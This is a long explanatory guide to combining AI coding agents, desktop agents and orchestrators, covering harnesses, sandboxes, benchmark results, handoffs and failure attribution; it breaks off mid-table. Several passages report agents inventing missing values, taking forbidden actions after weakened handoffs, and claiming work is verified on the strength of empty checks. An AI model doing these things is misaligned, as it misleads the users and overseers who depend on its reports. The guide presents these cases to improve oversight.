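# Using AI coding agents and desktop agents together, and checking what they do

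## What coding agents, desktop agents and orchestrators do

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after answering a question, an agent can search a folder, run a program, read the error message, change a file and run the program again before it returns to the person who set the task. Coding agents act by writing and running code, while desktop agents operate applications much as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. For larger jobs, people combine the two under an orchestrator, which divides the work and collects the results.

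Programmers were the first to use these tools, which have since spread to office work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), more than 5 million people were using Codex, the company's coding agent, every week by July 2026, and more than 1 million were using it for work outside software development.

### One turn of the loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs the actions it requests and adds the results to its context. The context is all the input the model has when it generates its next action: the task, the standing instructions, the files it has read and the output of earlier commands. *Agent loop*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines a turn as one cycle of model output, tool use and returned results.

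In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. Tests are short programs that run a piece of code and compare the outcome with the expected one. In the first turn, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and the harness returns output showing three failures. In the second, the model requests the file and its tests, and the harness adds their text to the context. In the third, the model edits the file and has the harness run the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth output is a plain-text message to the user about the repaired bug and the passing tests. Because it requests no tool, the harness ends the loop.

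The loop normally stops when the model requests no further action. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes this as the point when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information from the user. A user can also cap the number of turns or the money spent, and a cap of two turns would have stopped this repair before the edit. None of these rules depends on whether the work is correct. The model chose to run the tests a second time, although the loop did not require it.

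When the loop ends, the user has a closing message and an end state. The end state is the condition of the files, records and settings after the agent has stopped, which here means the new contents of auth.ts. The message only describes the end state and may not match it.

Each turn adds to the context. When the context nears its limit, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from the start of the job. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness reloads with every request.

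Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" as it is used here, for the layer that provides the tools and manages the context. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, the machine-learning author Raschka also distinguishes the model's decision loop from the software around it, but admits to using the two terms loosely. Because the harness carries out every action, it can also block one. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

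### Coding agents and desktop agents

A coding agent works through files and commands. Claude Code runs in a terminal, the window where a user types commands to the computer. When started in a folder, it can read and edit the files there and run any command the user could run. This makes it useful for many tasks besides software development. For example, it can write a script that reads a list of orders and computes an amount for each, and Anthropic lists writing documents and searching files as ordinary uses. Codex and the agents in Cursor, a code editor from the company of the same name, work in the same basic way.

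A desktop agent works by operating applications. To use the screen, the model requests a screenshot and the harness returns the image. The model then requests a click at some point on the image, or a line of typing, and the harness carries out the request. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives the model 17 such operations. The loop is the same one that repaired auth.ts, with a mouse and keyboard in place of the command line.

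Desktop agents often control the screen only as a last resort. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there is none, it may use a web browser, and it uses the mouse and keyboard when neither works, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

"Coding agent" and "desktop agent" describe ways of acting, and one product can do both. Anthropic says Claude Code can compile a Mac app, launch it, click through every button and take a screenshot of the result, in the same conversation where it wrote the code. Cowork runs on the same architecture as Claude Code and writes its own scripts when a task calls for them. OpenAI's desktop app puts Codex alongside Work, an agent for documents, spreadsheets and research that can also click and type in the user's applications.

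### Orchestrators

An orchestrator divides a job, gives the parts to other agents and collects their reports. Often it is an agent itself. The main agent in Claude Code can start subagents, each with its own context, which usually holds nothing from the earlier work. A subagent does its part and returns a summary, while the files it read and the commands it ran stay out of the main agent's context. Cowork similarly makes a plan, breaks complex work into subtasks and runs several at once, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. An orchestrator can also be an ordinary program. Anthropic offers its agent loop as a package that programmers can build into their own software, which can then divide the job using a fixed sequence of steps.

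The security firm Pluto Security took apart an earlier version of Cowork that ran on the user's own computer. It found that a parent agent started child agents, gave each a task and checked their transcripts at intervals for results. The children could not read one another's transcripts or start children of their own. These restrictions limit the damage any one child can do, but they also mean that a child gets information about another's work mainly from the parent or from shared files.

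### An invented example: the refund job

For example, a shop owner who has to refund 200 orders might give the whole job to an orchestrator. The orchestrator gives a coding agent a file that lists each order and the price the customer paid. The coding agent writes a script that computes the refund for each order and saves the amounts in a list. A desktop agent then enters the amounts from the list in the shop's accounting program and sends each customer a message.

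The script contains one error. It adds 20% tax to the prices in the export, which already include it. A customer who paid 120 euros, including 20 in tax, should get 120 back, but the script multiplies 120 by 1.2, so the shop refunds 144.

### Isolated machines and the user's own desktop

Where an agent's actions run determines what its mistakes can affect. Makers often run an agent's code on an isolated machine, meaning a virtual computer or container whose files and programs are separate from the user's. Others let the agent work directly on the user's computer, sometimes inside a sandbox, which is a set of limits the operating system enforces on what a command may read, change or contact.

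The arrangements change quickly. Cowork used to run on the user's device, with its code in a virtual machine there. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default. The older design survives only in existing desktop installations, which on the Pro and Max plans means tasks that users started on the device before October 6, 2026. Together with OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Capabilities*, Anthropic's documents give this picture for early December 2026:

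| Product and mode | Maker | Where its code runs | What it can reach on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local session | Anthropic | The user's computer | The project folder, other files with permission, any command the user could run |
| Cowork, cloud session | Anthropic | A temporary isolated machine on Anthropic's servers | Folders the user has connected, the browser and, if the user turns this on, the screen |
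| Codex, local | OpenAI | The user's computer, in a sandbox | By default it can change files only in the project folder and has no network access |
| Codex Cloud | OpenAI | An isolated container on OpenAI's machines | Nothing |
| Work in the desktop app, local chat | OpenAI | The user's computer | Files and applications the user allows |
| Cursor cloud agent | Cursor | Its own isolated machine, which has its own desktop | Nothing |

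A desktop agent can work on a machine other than the user's, as the last row shows. A Cursor cloud agent has its own virtual machine, where it starts the software it has built and clicks through it. The user can take over that remote desktop at any time. Cursor's *Agent computer use* reports that such agents create more than 30% of the code changes the company merges into its own software. OpenAI also gave Codex Cloud a browser and a desktop inside its cloud environment on December 2, 2026, according to DoNews' *OpenAI升级Codex Cloud，新增浏览器与桌面操作能力* (2026), a short machine-written news item.

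The shop's accounting program, however, is on the owner's computer. If the owner gave the refund job to Cowork, the script would run on an isolated machine at Anthropic, but the clicks would act on the real program. Anthropic warns that no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications when it uses the screen. The harness requires the user's permission for each application and blocks some, such as trading platforms, by default. Anthropic also strongly advises against using the feature to manage financial accounts, and the refund job comes close to that.

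Codex has a similar gap. Its Computer Use feature works in desktop applications on macOS and Windows and can change things outside the project folder. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, those changes may not appear in the pane where the user reviews the agent's edits until an application saves them to disk in a file the project tracks.

Isolation has another limit, even when the agent never touches the user's screen. It protects the user's computer, but in Anthropic's words "it doesn't change what Claude can read or do" through the access the user has granted. A message sent through a mail connector reaches its recipient wherever the agent is running. Claude Code can restore a file to the version it saved before an edit, but it cannot reverse a change in a remote database or service in this way.

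### Where a person stands in the process

A person can take part at three points: giving the task, approving actions and accepting the result.

The user gives the task by saying what the result should be and supplying the files. OpenAI advises users of its Work agent to describe the outcome they want and to add constraints and criteria for review. In the refund job, the owner could state at this point that the prices include tax.

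Approval happens while the agents work. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command, and the user allows or refuses. Software can now do much of this. In Claude Code's usual starting mode, a model called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classes as risky. Users of OpenAI's Codex can have a reviewer agent answer approval requests for them. These reviews mostly check for danger. The Codex reviewer checks for data leaks, attempts to find passwords and keys, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. A refund of 144 euros, entered in a program the agent has permission to use, does not appear to be any of these.

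Accepting the result means deciding that the work is right and can be used. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives the example of a user who asks for a "like" button on a web page. Claude edits the code, runs the tests and hands the work back, and the user tries the button by hand before writing the next request. Anthropic suggests writing those manual steps into an instruction file so that Claude can do more of the checking itself.

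Delegated checking means letting the agents decide whether the result is acceptable, and it can be partial or complete. A Cursor cloud agent attaches screenshots, videos and logs to its proposed change, and a person who reviews them still makes the decision, but relies on evidence the agent produced. The shop's owner delegates the checking completely by reading only the agents' closing message that they have issued all 200 refunds, without comparing any refund with what the customer paid.

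## Choosing code or the screen for each step

An agent can change a customer's record by running a script that edits the data, sending a request through a direct connection to the application, or opening the application and clicking. In a set-up with several agents, the orchestrator usually chooses the method for each part of a job. The choice affects how long the work takes, what can go wrong and what evidence remains for a later check.

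### What speaks for each route

Code suits repetitive steps. A script that computes one refund can compute 200 with no extra work for the agent. It applies the same instructions to every refund, so a mistake in the script usually affects all of them. Code also needs data it can reach, such as a spreadsheet file, but some applications keep their records where no script can safely change them.

A direct connection usually relies on an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that an application accepts from other programs. For example, Anthropic says that fetching messages from Slack, the workplace chat service, takes seconds through a connection, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. But a connection offers only the operations its maker has built.

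An agent that works through the screen can use almost anything a person can operate. According to The Decoder, Microsoft recommends this approach for old systems without an API, mobile apps that restrict outside access, and work that requires looking, such as testing an interface. Where an API covers only part of a system, Microsoft recommends combining the API with screen control.

Clicking takes many more steps, and each one can go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, up from 76.9% for the previous model. The benchmark tests how well a model locates targets on the crowded, high-resolution screens of professional software. Ordinary buttons are easier to hit, and an agent that sees the next screenshot can often correct a mistake. Still, small error rates add up. If each of the 200 refunds takes five clicks or entries, and each has a 99.9%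 chance of being right, the chance of making no mistakes in all 1,000 is only about 37%.

The routes also leave different traces. A script remains as a file that someone can read and run again. According to the model instructions printed in *ToolCUA* (2026), which describes a system that mixes clicks with direct connections, a click usually returns only a word such as "Success", followed by a new screenshot. "Success" confirms that the click happened, but someone has to look at the screenshot to see whether it landed in the right field. A request through a connection returns a structured record, sometimes with no visible change on the screen.

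### CoAct-1: a Programmer and a GUI Operator

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses between code and the screen for each subtask. It has three agents. The Orchestrator plans and never operates the computer. The Programmer writes and runs scripts. The GUI Operator clicks and types in the graphical user interface (GUI), which is the windows, menus and buttons of an application.

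For the refund job, the system would start with the owner's request and a screenshot. The Orchestrator would describe the screenshot, plan the work and pick one worker for the first subtask. It has instructions to try the Programmer first for file operations, so the Programmer would compute the refunds. The Programmer can write a script, read the output and revise the script for up to 20 rounds. A separate model then summarizes the commands, the important output, the changed files, any errors and what still needs checking. The Orchestrator keeps this summary, and the system clears the Programmer's memory. This keeps old details out of the next subtask but loses anything the summary omitted.

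The GUI Operator would then enter the amounts. The Orchestrator gets its report of what it did and what it sees, along with a final screenshot, and the system clears this worker's memory too. Each assignment allows 25 actions and the Orchestrator has 15 rounds, which limits the system to 375 screen actions. That is fewer than two per refund, so CoAct-1 could not enter all 200 refunds through the screen.

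The paper describes the Orchestrator receiving a summary and a screenshot after every subtask, but in the Orchestrator's printed instructions, no screenshot follows the Programmer's work. An application that is already open may also keep showing the old version of a file after a script changes it. The Orchestrator therefore has to send the GUI Operator to reopen the file to see the result.

### What OSWorld measures

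Song and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop. The tasks involve office programs, a browser, email, a code editor and system settings, and many need more than one application. Each task starts from a prepared state, such as a certain file being open. When the agent stops, a program checks the end state. It might check that an exported file exists, that the file has the expected contents and that an email was sent. A task passes only if the end state meets every requirement, regardless of the agent's closing message.

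The researchers ran the full system and two cut-down versions, one restricted to code and one to the screen:

| Tasks passed (%) | Code only | Screen only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 40.88 | 43.50 | 64.80 |
| Browser, email and video player | 16.17 | 58.80 | 66.51 |
| Image and code editors | 53.06 | 69.38 | 71.82 |
| Operating system | 62.50 | 79.16 | 75.00 |
| Several applications | 29.63 | 35.68 | 47.87 |
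| **All tasks** | **35.73** | **50.68** | **60.76** |
| Average steps | 1.14 | 11.20 | 10.15 |

Office work gained most from combining code and the screen. On the 24 operating-system tasks, the screen-only version did better, but by only one task.

The step counts are hard to compare because one step can be a whole script or a single click, and the code-only average covers only the tasks the code-only version passed, which were probably the easiest to script. Having both code and the screen available saved about one step compared with the screen alone, but the larger benefit was that the system finished more tasks.

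The score depended heavily on the Orchestrator's model. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's o3 with the smaller o4-mini in that role and kept the same two workers, the score fell from 60.76% to 43.43%, below that of the screen-only version. Giving the Programmer the stronger model did not help, as the score was 58.72%. The Orchestrator also inspects results and decides when to stop, so bad choices between code and screen may explain only part of the fall.

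### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Those results are more than a year old, and the best systems now have little room left to improve on the original OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from August 7, lists the top system at 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using only the screen, 25 points more than CoAct-1 scored using both code and the screen. The human score is 72.4%, according to gentic.news.

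The tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced them with 108 tasks that take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, matching receipts in an inbox with bank charges, and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its partial score, which gives credit for each part of the required end state, was 54.8%.

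Scores have risen quickly since. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, on the subset of tasks that works without internet access. Steel.dev, which collects such results, lists a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, with 41.7% of tasks fully completed, although Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run. It also lists an agent from Simular with a partial score of 73.0% and 28.25% of tasks fully completed. These results can't be ranked exactly because the methods differ. But full completion is far below the partial score for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Simular's agent, and a person who hands over a whole job usually needs all of it done.

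### Does the choice still matter?

The screen's disadvantage in success rates is shrinking as agents get better at using it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave the same model the same operations through a screen and through an API. Across four sets of tasks, the results differed by at most four points, and the screen did better in two. The tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and marking objects in scans and videos, so the result may not apply to bookkeeping.

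*GUI vs. CLI*, a comparison on desktop tasks, found larger gaps, in both directions. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent passed 48.2%. The command-line agents worked through "skills", which are operations prepared for particular applications. After the researchers added missing skills, guided by an automatic verifier, the command-line pass rate reached 69.3%. An orchestrator therefore needs to check that the necessary commands exist before choosing code.

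An agent may also ignore a good route. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) added direct tools to the original OSWorld, and most models then completed more tasks in fewer steps. But *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports that even strong models used the tools on only 36.3% of tasks, and cites a finding that adding tools can make a screen agent worse. The low figure is partly reasonable because some of the tasks do not benefit from a tool, but it still suggests giving the agent an explicit rule, as CoAct-1 does for files and Cowork does for connectors.

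Agents that switch back and forth between code and the screen seem to do badly. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, and scored zero on 19% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between those and the screen, and scored zero on 31%. MiniMax M3, which switched most between the two, scored zero on 45%. These results come from one run per model, and a weaker model may switch because it is already failing. GPT-5.5's preference for code also had a drawback, as it did worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen during the task.

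Newer systems still divide the work this way. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) has one role inspect files and run scripts from the command line, and uses screen actions for the rest, all on the same virtual machine. For the refund job, the strongest reasons to prefer code or a connection are now probably speed and the record it leaves.

### AOrchestra: a new worker for each subtask

CoAct-1 always has the same two workers. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the orchestrator assemble a new worker for every subtask from four parts:

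- **Instruction:** what the worker must achieve, and what counts as success.
- **Context:** the facts from earlier work that it needs.
- **Tools:** the actions it may take.
- **Model:** the language model that will do the work.

The orchestrator can only delegate, which starts a worker with these four parts, or finish, which returns the final answer. A worker sees only its instruction and context and can use only the tools it received. It sends back a short result, any files it made and any error messages.

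For the refund script, the instruction would be to compute each customer's refund, and the tools would be file access and code execution. A small, cheap model might be enough. The context would have to include the fact that the listed prices already contain tax. Without that fact, a worker could follow its instruction perfectly and still produce the 144-euro refund.

The researchers tested how much context to pass on, using 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Workers given only an instruction solved 43 tasks, those given the orchestrator's entire context solved 42, and those given a selection from it solved 48. A lead of five or six tasks out of 50 is suggestive at best, but it makes sense that both missing facts and irrelevant ones would hurt performance.

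On the whole GAIA set, AOrchestra scored 80.00% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in every role, while a single agent running a simple loop on the same model scored 49.09%. But AOrchestra cost $0.79 per task and the single agent $0.07, so some of the gain may have come from doing more work. The choice of orchestrator mattered, as it did in CoAct-1. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and the workers stayed the same, the score dropped to 56.97%. On a sample of 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, AOrchestra with DeepSeek-V3.2 workers solved 76%, while a simple single agent using that model solved 84%.

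### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) tested whether several agents are better than one. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. One arrangement was a single agent, and the other four were teams: agents working separately, agents under an orchestrator, agents talking to each other directly, and a mixture of the last two. To make the comparison fair, all five had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

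| Work | Single agent's score | Change with an orchestrator | Range across the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% to +6% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70% to −39% |

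Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team split these steps among three agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent, and the messages between them used up the budget.

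Teams also tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The pattern spans six benchmarks, but the statistical model behind it explains only some of the variation in scores. The software and command-line results rest on 20 tasks per combination, so small differences in those results may be noise. The newest models in the study date from 2025. If the pattern holds, teams should be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models get stronger.

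In the study, separate agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that poor coordination caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. An orchestrator that inspects results does seem to contain mistakes better than a program that just joins the workers' answers together, but by much less than the larger figures suggest.

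Several agents can still help with screen work. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager model draws a graph of subtasks and their dependencies and starts several screen agents in parallel. Success rates rose by 4.7% on OSWorld and by 25.5% on another benchmark, Odysseys, and the work took less time on both. This fits the financial result, since parallel agents can help when parts of a job don't have to wait for each other.

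### Dividing the refund job

Most steps in the refund job depend on the one before. The amounts have to be worked out before anyone can enter them, and the messages should go out only after the refunds are in the accounting program. Using a team of agents would therefore help little, and a single agent that can both write code and use the screen might do the whole job. The owner may still prefer two agents, because the coding agent then needs no access to the accounting program.

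The coding agent computes the 200 refund amounts with one script and saves them in a list. If the script adds tax by mistake, every amount is wrong. But the mistake is in one line that someone can read, and fixing it before the next step corrects the whole list.

For the entries, the orchestrator should first find out whether the accounting program has a direct connection or can import a list. Either would avoid about a thousand clicks and leave a record of what the agent submitted. Otherwise the desktop agent enters the amounts on the screen, where a mistake may affect only one customer and be harder to find. One agent working through a single list is slower but safer than two agents each taking half. The entries do not depend on each other, so they could be split, but the two agents would be sharing one program on one computer, and any overlap in their lists could refund a customer twice.

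The messages go last, through a connection to the shop's email, because the owner cannot take them back.

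## Handing work from one agent to another

When the coding agent in the refund job finishes, the desktop agent starts from a list of 200 amounts. If the coding agent misread something or guessed, the desktop agent has little chance of noticing, because it usually sees none of the earlier work.

### What passes at a handoff

A handoff usually consists of an instruction, some files, a summary of the earlier work and a claim that the work is complete. *Context Engineering for Multi-Agent LLM Code Assistants* (Haseeb, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in Claude Code. The orchestrator gives each subagent an excerpt from a plan, the code that a search found relevant, and instructions for its step. When the work is done, the orchestrator can return a summary and a diff, which lists every line the agents added or removed.

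Each of these can introduce an error. The instruction may be wrong, for example by telling the coding agent to add tax. The next program may misread a correct file. If the script writes 120.50 and the accounting program uses a point to separate thousands, the customer may get 12,050 euros. A summary can leave out that the coding agent was unsure whether the prices included tax. A claim like "amounts verified" may rest on a check that could not have found the mistake, such as running the same formula twice and getting 144 both times.

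### How a doubt gets lost

Suppose the coding agent was almost evenly split on whether the prices included tax. It had to pick one reading to write the list, and an agent with no doubts would have written the same list. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that the next agent then trusts the output more than the decision behind it deserves. In their tests, every model was less overconfident about earlier work when a signal of uncertainty came with it. The researchers would prefer to pass on part of the model's internal state, because a single confidence score does not show what the doubt was about. A written sentence about the doubt is cruder, but a person can read it.

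A doubt can also remain in the text but be worded too weakly to stop the next agent. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented office tasks in which a condition had to be met before an action, such as a security review before sending a document outside the company. A reviewing agent spotted the missing approval every time. A model then wrote the handoff, and another agent chose an action without seeing the full policy. When the handoff stated the condition directly, no agent took a forbidden action. After several rounds of summarizing, 97.2% of the handoffs had weakened or lost the condition, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the handoff left the problem for someone else to resolve, they did so in 60.8% of cases. Some of these handoffs still mentioned the approval, but as a formality.

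The researchers then repaired 64 handoffs by adding four facts: that the agent must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The instruction to stop mattered most. In a separate comparison, 73.4% of agents still took the forbidden action when only the missing condition was added, but none did when only the stop label was added. The acting agents had been told to treat the handoff as authoritative, so real failure rates may be lower. Still, the result suggests that "do not enter these amounts until the owner confirms whether prices include tax" is a much better warning than "prices may include tax".

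Summaries of summaries lose information. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough space for the rules, since a model given the designer's own short note won 95.8% of the time. Yet all six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

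Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Instructing the writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. An orchestrator should therefore save the full log and write each new summary from it. CoAct-1, which clears a worker's memory after summarizing its work, would have to save the log first.

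The refund job has only a few handoffs and its rules are not hidden, so it should lose less than Liu's chains. Notes also help when one agent takes over from another. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through software repairs and let a successor continue from the code alone, the full log, or various kinds of notes. A successor with too little information may inspect files again and repeat tests. According to Liu, the extra material reduced the successor's work, but its effect on the number of tasks solved was smaller and depended on the model.

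### An account from Scale AI

An operations lead at Scale AI, which tests models and produces training data for AI developers, said in a 2026 interview that workflows often broke when four or more tools had to exchange information, because an error in one tool passed to the next. Workflows with one or two tools, and perhaps three, usually ran without problems. The lead's team mostly used Claude Code and Cowork, with Codex for about 30% of the work and Cursor for the rest (Asplund, *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*).

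One workflow connected Linear, Airtable, Monday, the company's internal hub and Slack. It was supposed to create an issue, add it to a project plan, notify someone on Slack and build a dashboard in Airtable. It broke many times, and the team could not tell whether the fault was in Airtable or Slack. Finding and fixing the cause took four or five days.

This is one person's experience, without counts of successes and failures, and the limit of three tools is only a rough guide. But problems might grow quickly as tools are added, because if every tool has to exchange data with every other, three tools have three connections and five have ten.

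The lead described four kinds of error that would be easy to miss in the refund job:

- **An outdated copy.** Someone copies an onboarding document and later updates only one of the two versions. An agent with a link to the other version follows old rules. The shop's refund policy could go out of date in the same way.
- **An invented value.** When a link is broken or a service is down, an agent sometimes makes up the missing information and passes it on. In the refund job, it might replace a missing price with the product's current list price.
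- **A changed format.** The same information may exist as a spreadsheet, a plain data file and a presentation, and the agent has to convert it at each step.
- **An abandoned attempt.** An agent edits some code, decides on another approach and does not reverse its first edits. The final code then contains parts of both attempts, and a developer cannot easily tell which belong together.

To keep agents from inventing values, the lead wants them to respond to problems at three levels. An agent should solve a simple problem itself. For a moderately complex one, it should propose a solution and ask whether to go ahead. If it has lost information or cannot find a way forward, it should stop, say exactly where this happened and ask for guidance. However, the agent has to recognize which level applies, and a coding agent that never considers whether the prices include tax will not ask about it.

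The same team has a handoff that works fairly well. Cowork compares reviewers' feedback on submitted work with the written rules and posts possible mistakes to Slack for specialists. Each post includes the task number, the type of error and a comparison with the rules. The lead says that about 85% of these judgments are now right, up from about 40%, after the team clarified the rules and split each judgment into 25 to 30 smaller criteria. Specialists still disagree with one or two judgments in ten, but can do so quickly because the post shows them where to look.

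### Kinds of failure in agent teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines 14 kinds of failure, based on a close reading of 150 logs. Human annotators who applied the definitions agreed well, with a kappa score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labeled 1,642 logs from seven systems.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
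|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), departing from the task's specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

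In one of the study's examples, an agent operating a phone app had the username format the login required but did not pass it to the agent supervising it. The supervisor did not ask for it, and the logins kept failing. The study labeled under 1% of failures as withheld information. That figure probably understates the problem, because omissions are hard to see in a log and the same event can fit several categories. The tax error, for example, could count as a failure to ask, an incorrect check or a poor specification.

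The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may repeat steps less often. The shares also describe only the mix of failures, not how often teams fail. The two fixes the researchers report raised success rates by 9.4% and 15.6%, so better design helped but left many failures. The categories still help in deciding where to put checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches them to the specification each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final result.

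### Finding the agent responsible

After a failure, someone has to find where it began. The log may look normal throughout, because faulty runs often finish without any error message (*MAESTRO*, 2026).

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could identify the agent and the step responsible for a team's failure. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers tried giving a model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

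Later methods do much better on the same failures. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model first turns the log into a map of which work relied on which earlier output. A second agent then starts from a suspicious point on the map and works backward, checking the original log before it moves the blame to an earlier step.

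It is still hard to find where a failure began in a long log. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failures in which a median of 48 steps followed the original error. The paper's best method retrieves suspicious steps and compares them with the instructions the agent had received.

| Failures | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | Various | 53.5% | 14.2% |
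| Who&When, 126 failures of automatically generated teams | Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, 58 failures of hand-built teams | Claude Opus 5 | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| LongRCA, all 1,140 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA, sample of 200 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| LongRCA, sample of 200 | Kimi K3 | 61.5% | 31.5% |

Naming the agent at fault is easier partly because there are few agents to choose from. On the full LongRCA set, always blaming the role most often at fault for each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time.

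Scores can also look better than they should. Each of the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro, a dataset described in *ReCast* (2026), was made by inserting one error into a successful run. The correct answer is therefore known, but the runs average only 7.5 steps, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because existing methods already find nearly all the errors in them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that errors may tend to occur at similar positions in the logs, so a method can score well by guessing the position.

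People find the task hard too. Two annotators who independently examined the same LongRCA failure named the same step in 40.3% of cases, and experts settled the disagreements. Agreement was higher in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where at least two of three annotators gave the same answer for 91.9% of coding failures. Some failures may have no single right answer because two agents contributed to the mistake.

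LongRCA attributes an error to the instruction if the instruction already contained it, and to the recipient only if the recipient introduced it. The orchestrator would therefore be at fault for the wrong refunds if it told the coding agent to add tax, but the coding agent would be at fault if it added tax when the orchestrator had not mentioned it. Among 80 failures with recorded handoffs, mostly in software work, the original error was in a handoff in 41.

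One LongRCA failure closely resembles the tax error. An agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later agents checked the plan and corrected the budget for food and activities, but left the hotel total unchanged. An agent can check the arithmetic without knowing what the price means, just as someone can check the multiplication in a refund list without knowing what the amounts mean.

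### A handoff record

A record made at the handoff can save much of this investigation. The Scale AI lead wants diffs for every set of changes and a log of every tool call. The evidence above suggests adding the source and version of each input, the assumptions the agent made, and what nobody has checked. If something must happen before the next step, the record should begin with an instruction to stop.

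Software should produce as much of the record as possible. The harness can save the tool calls, compute the diffs and note each file's version without relying on the agent's memory or judgment. The record's layout also matters. Bakish and colleagues found that just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in finding the decisive step from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Claude Opus 5 gained only about two points, so strong models may need less help from the layout.

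In the refund job, the coding agent might hand over the list with the message "Refunds ready for all 200 orders, amounts verified." A more useful record would look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
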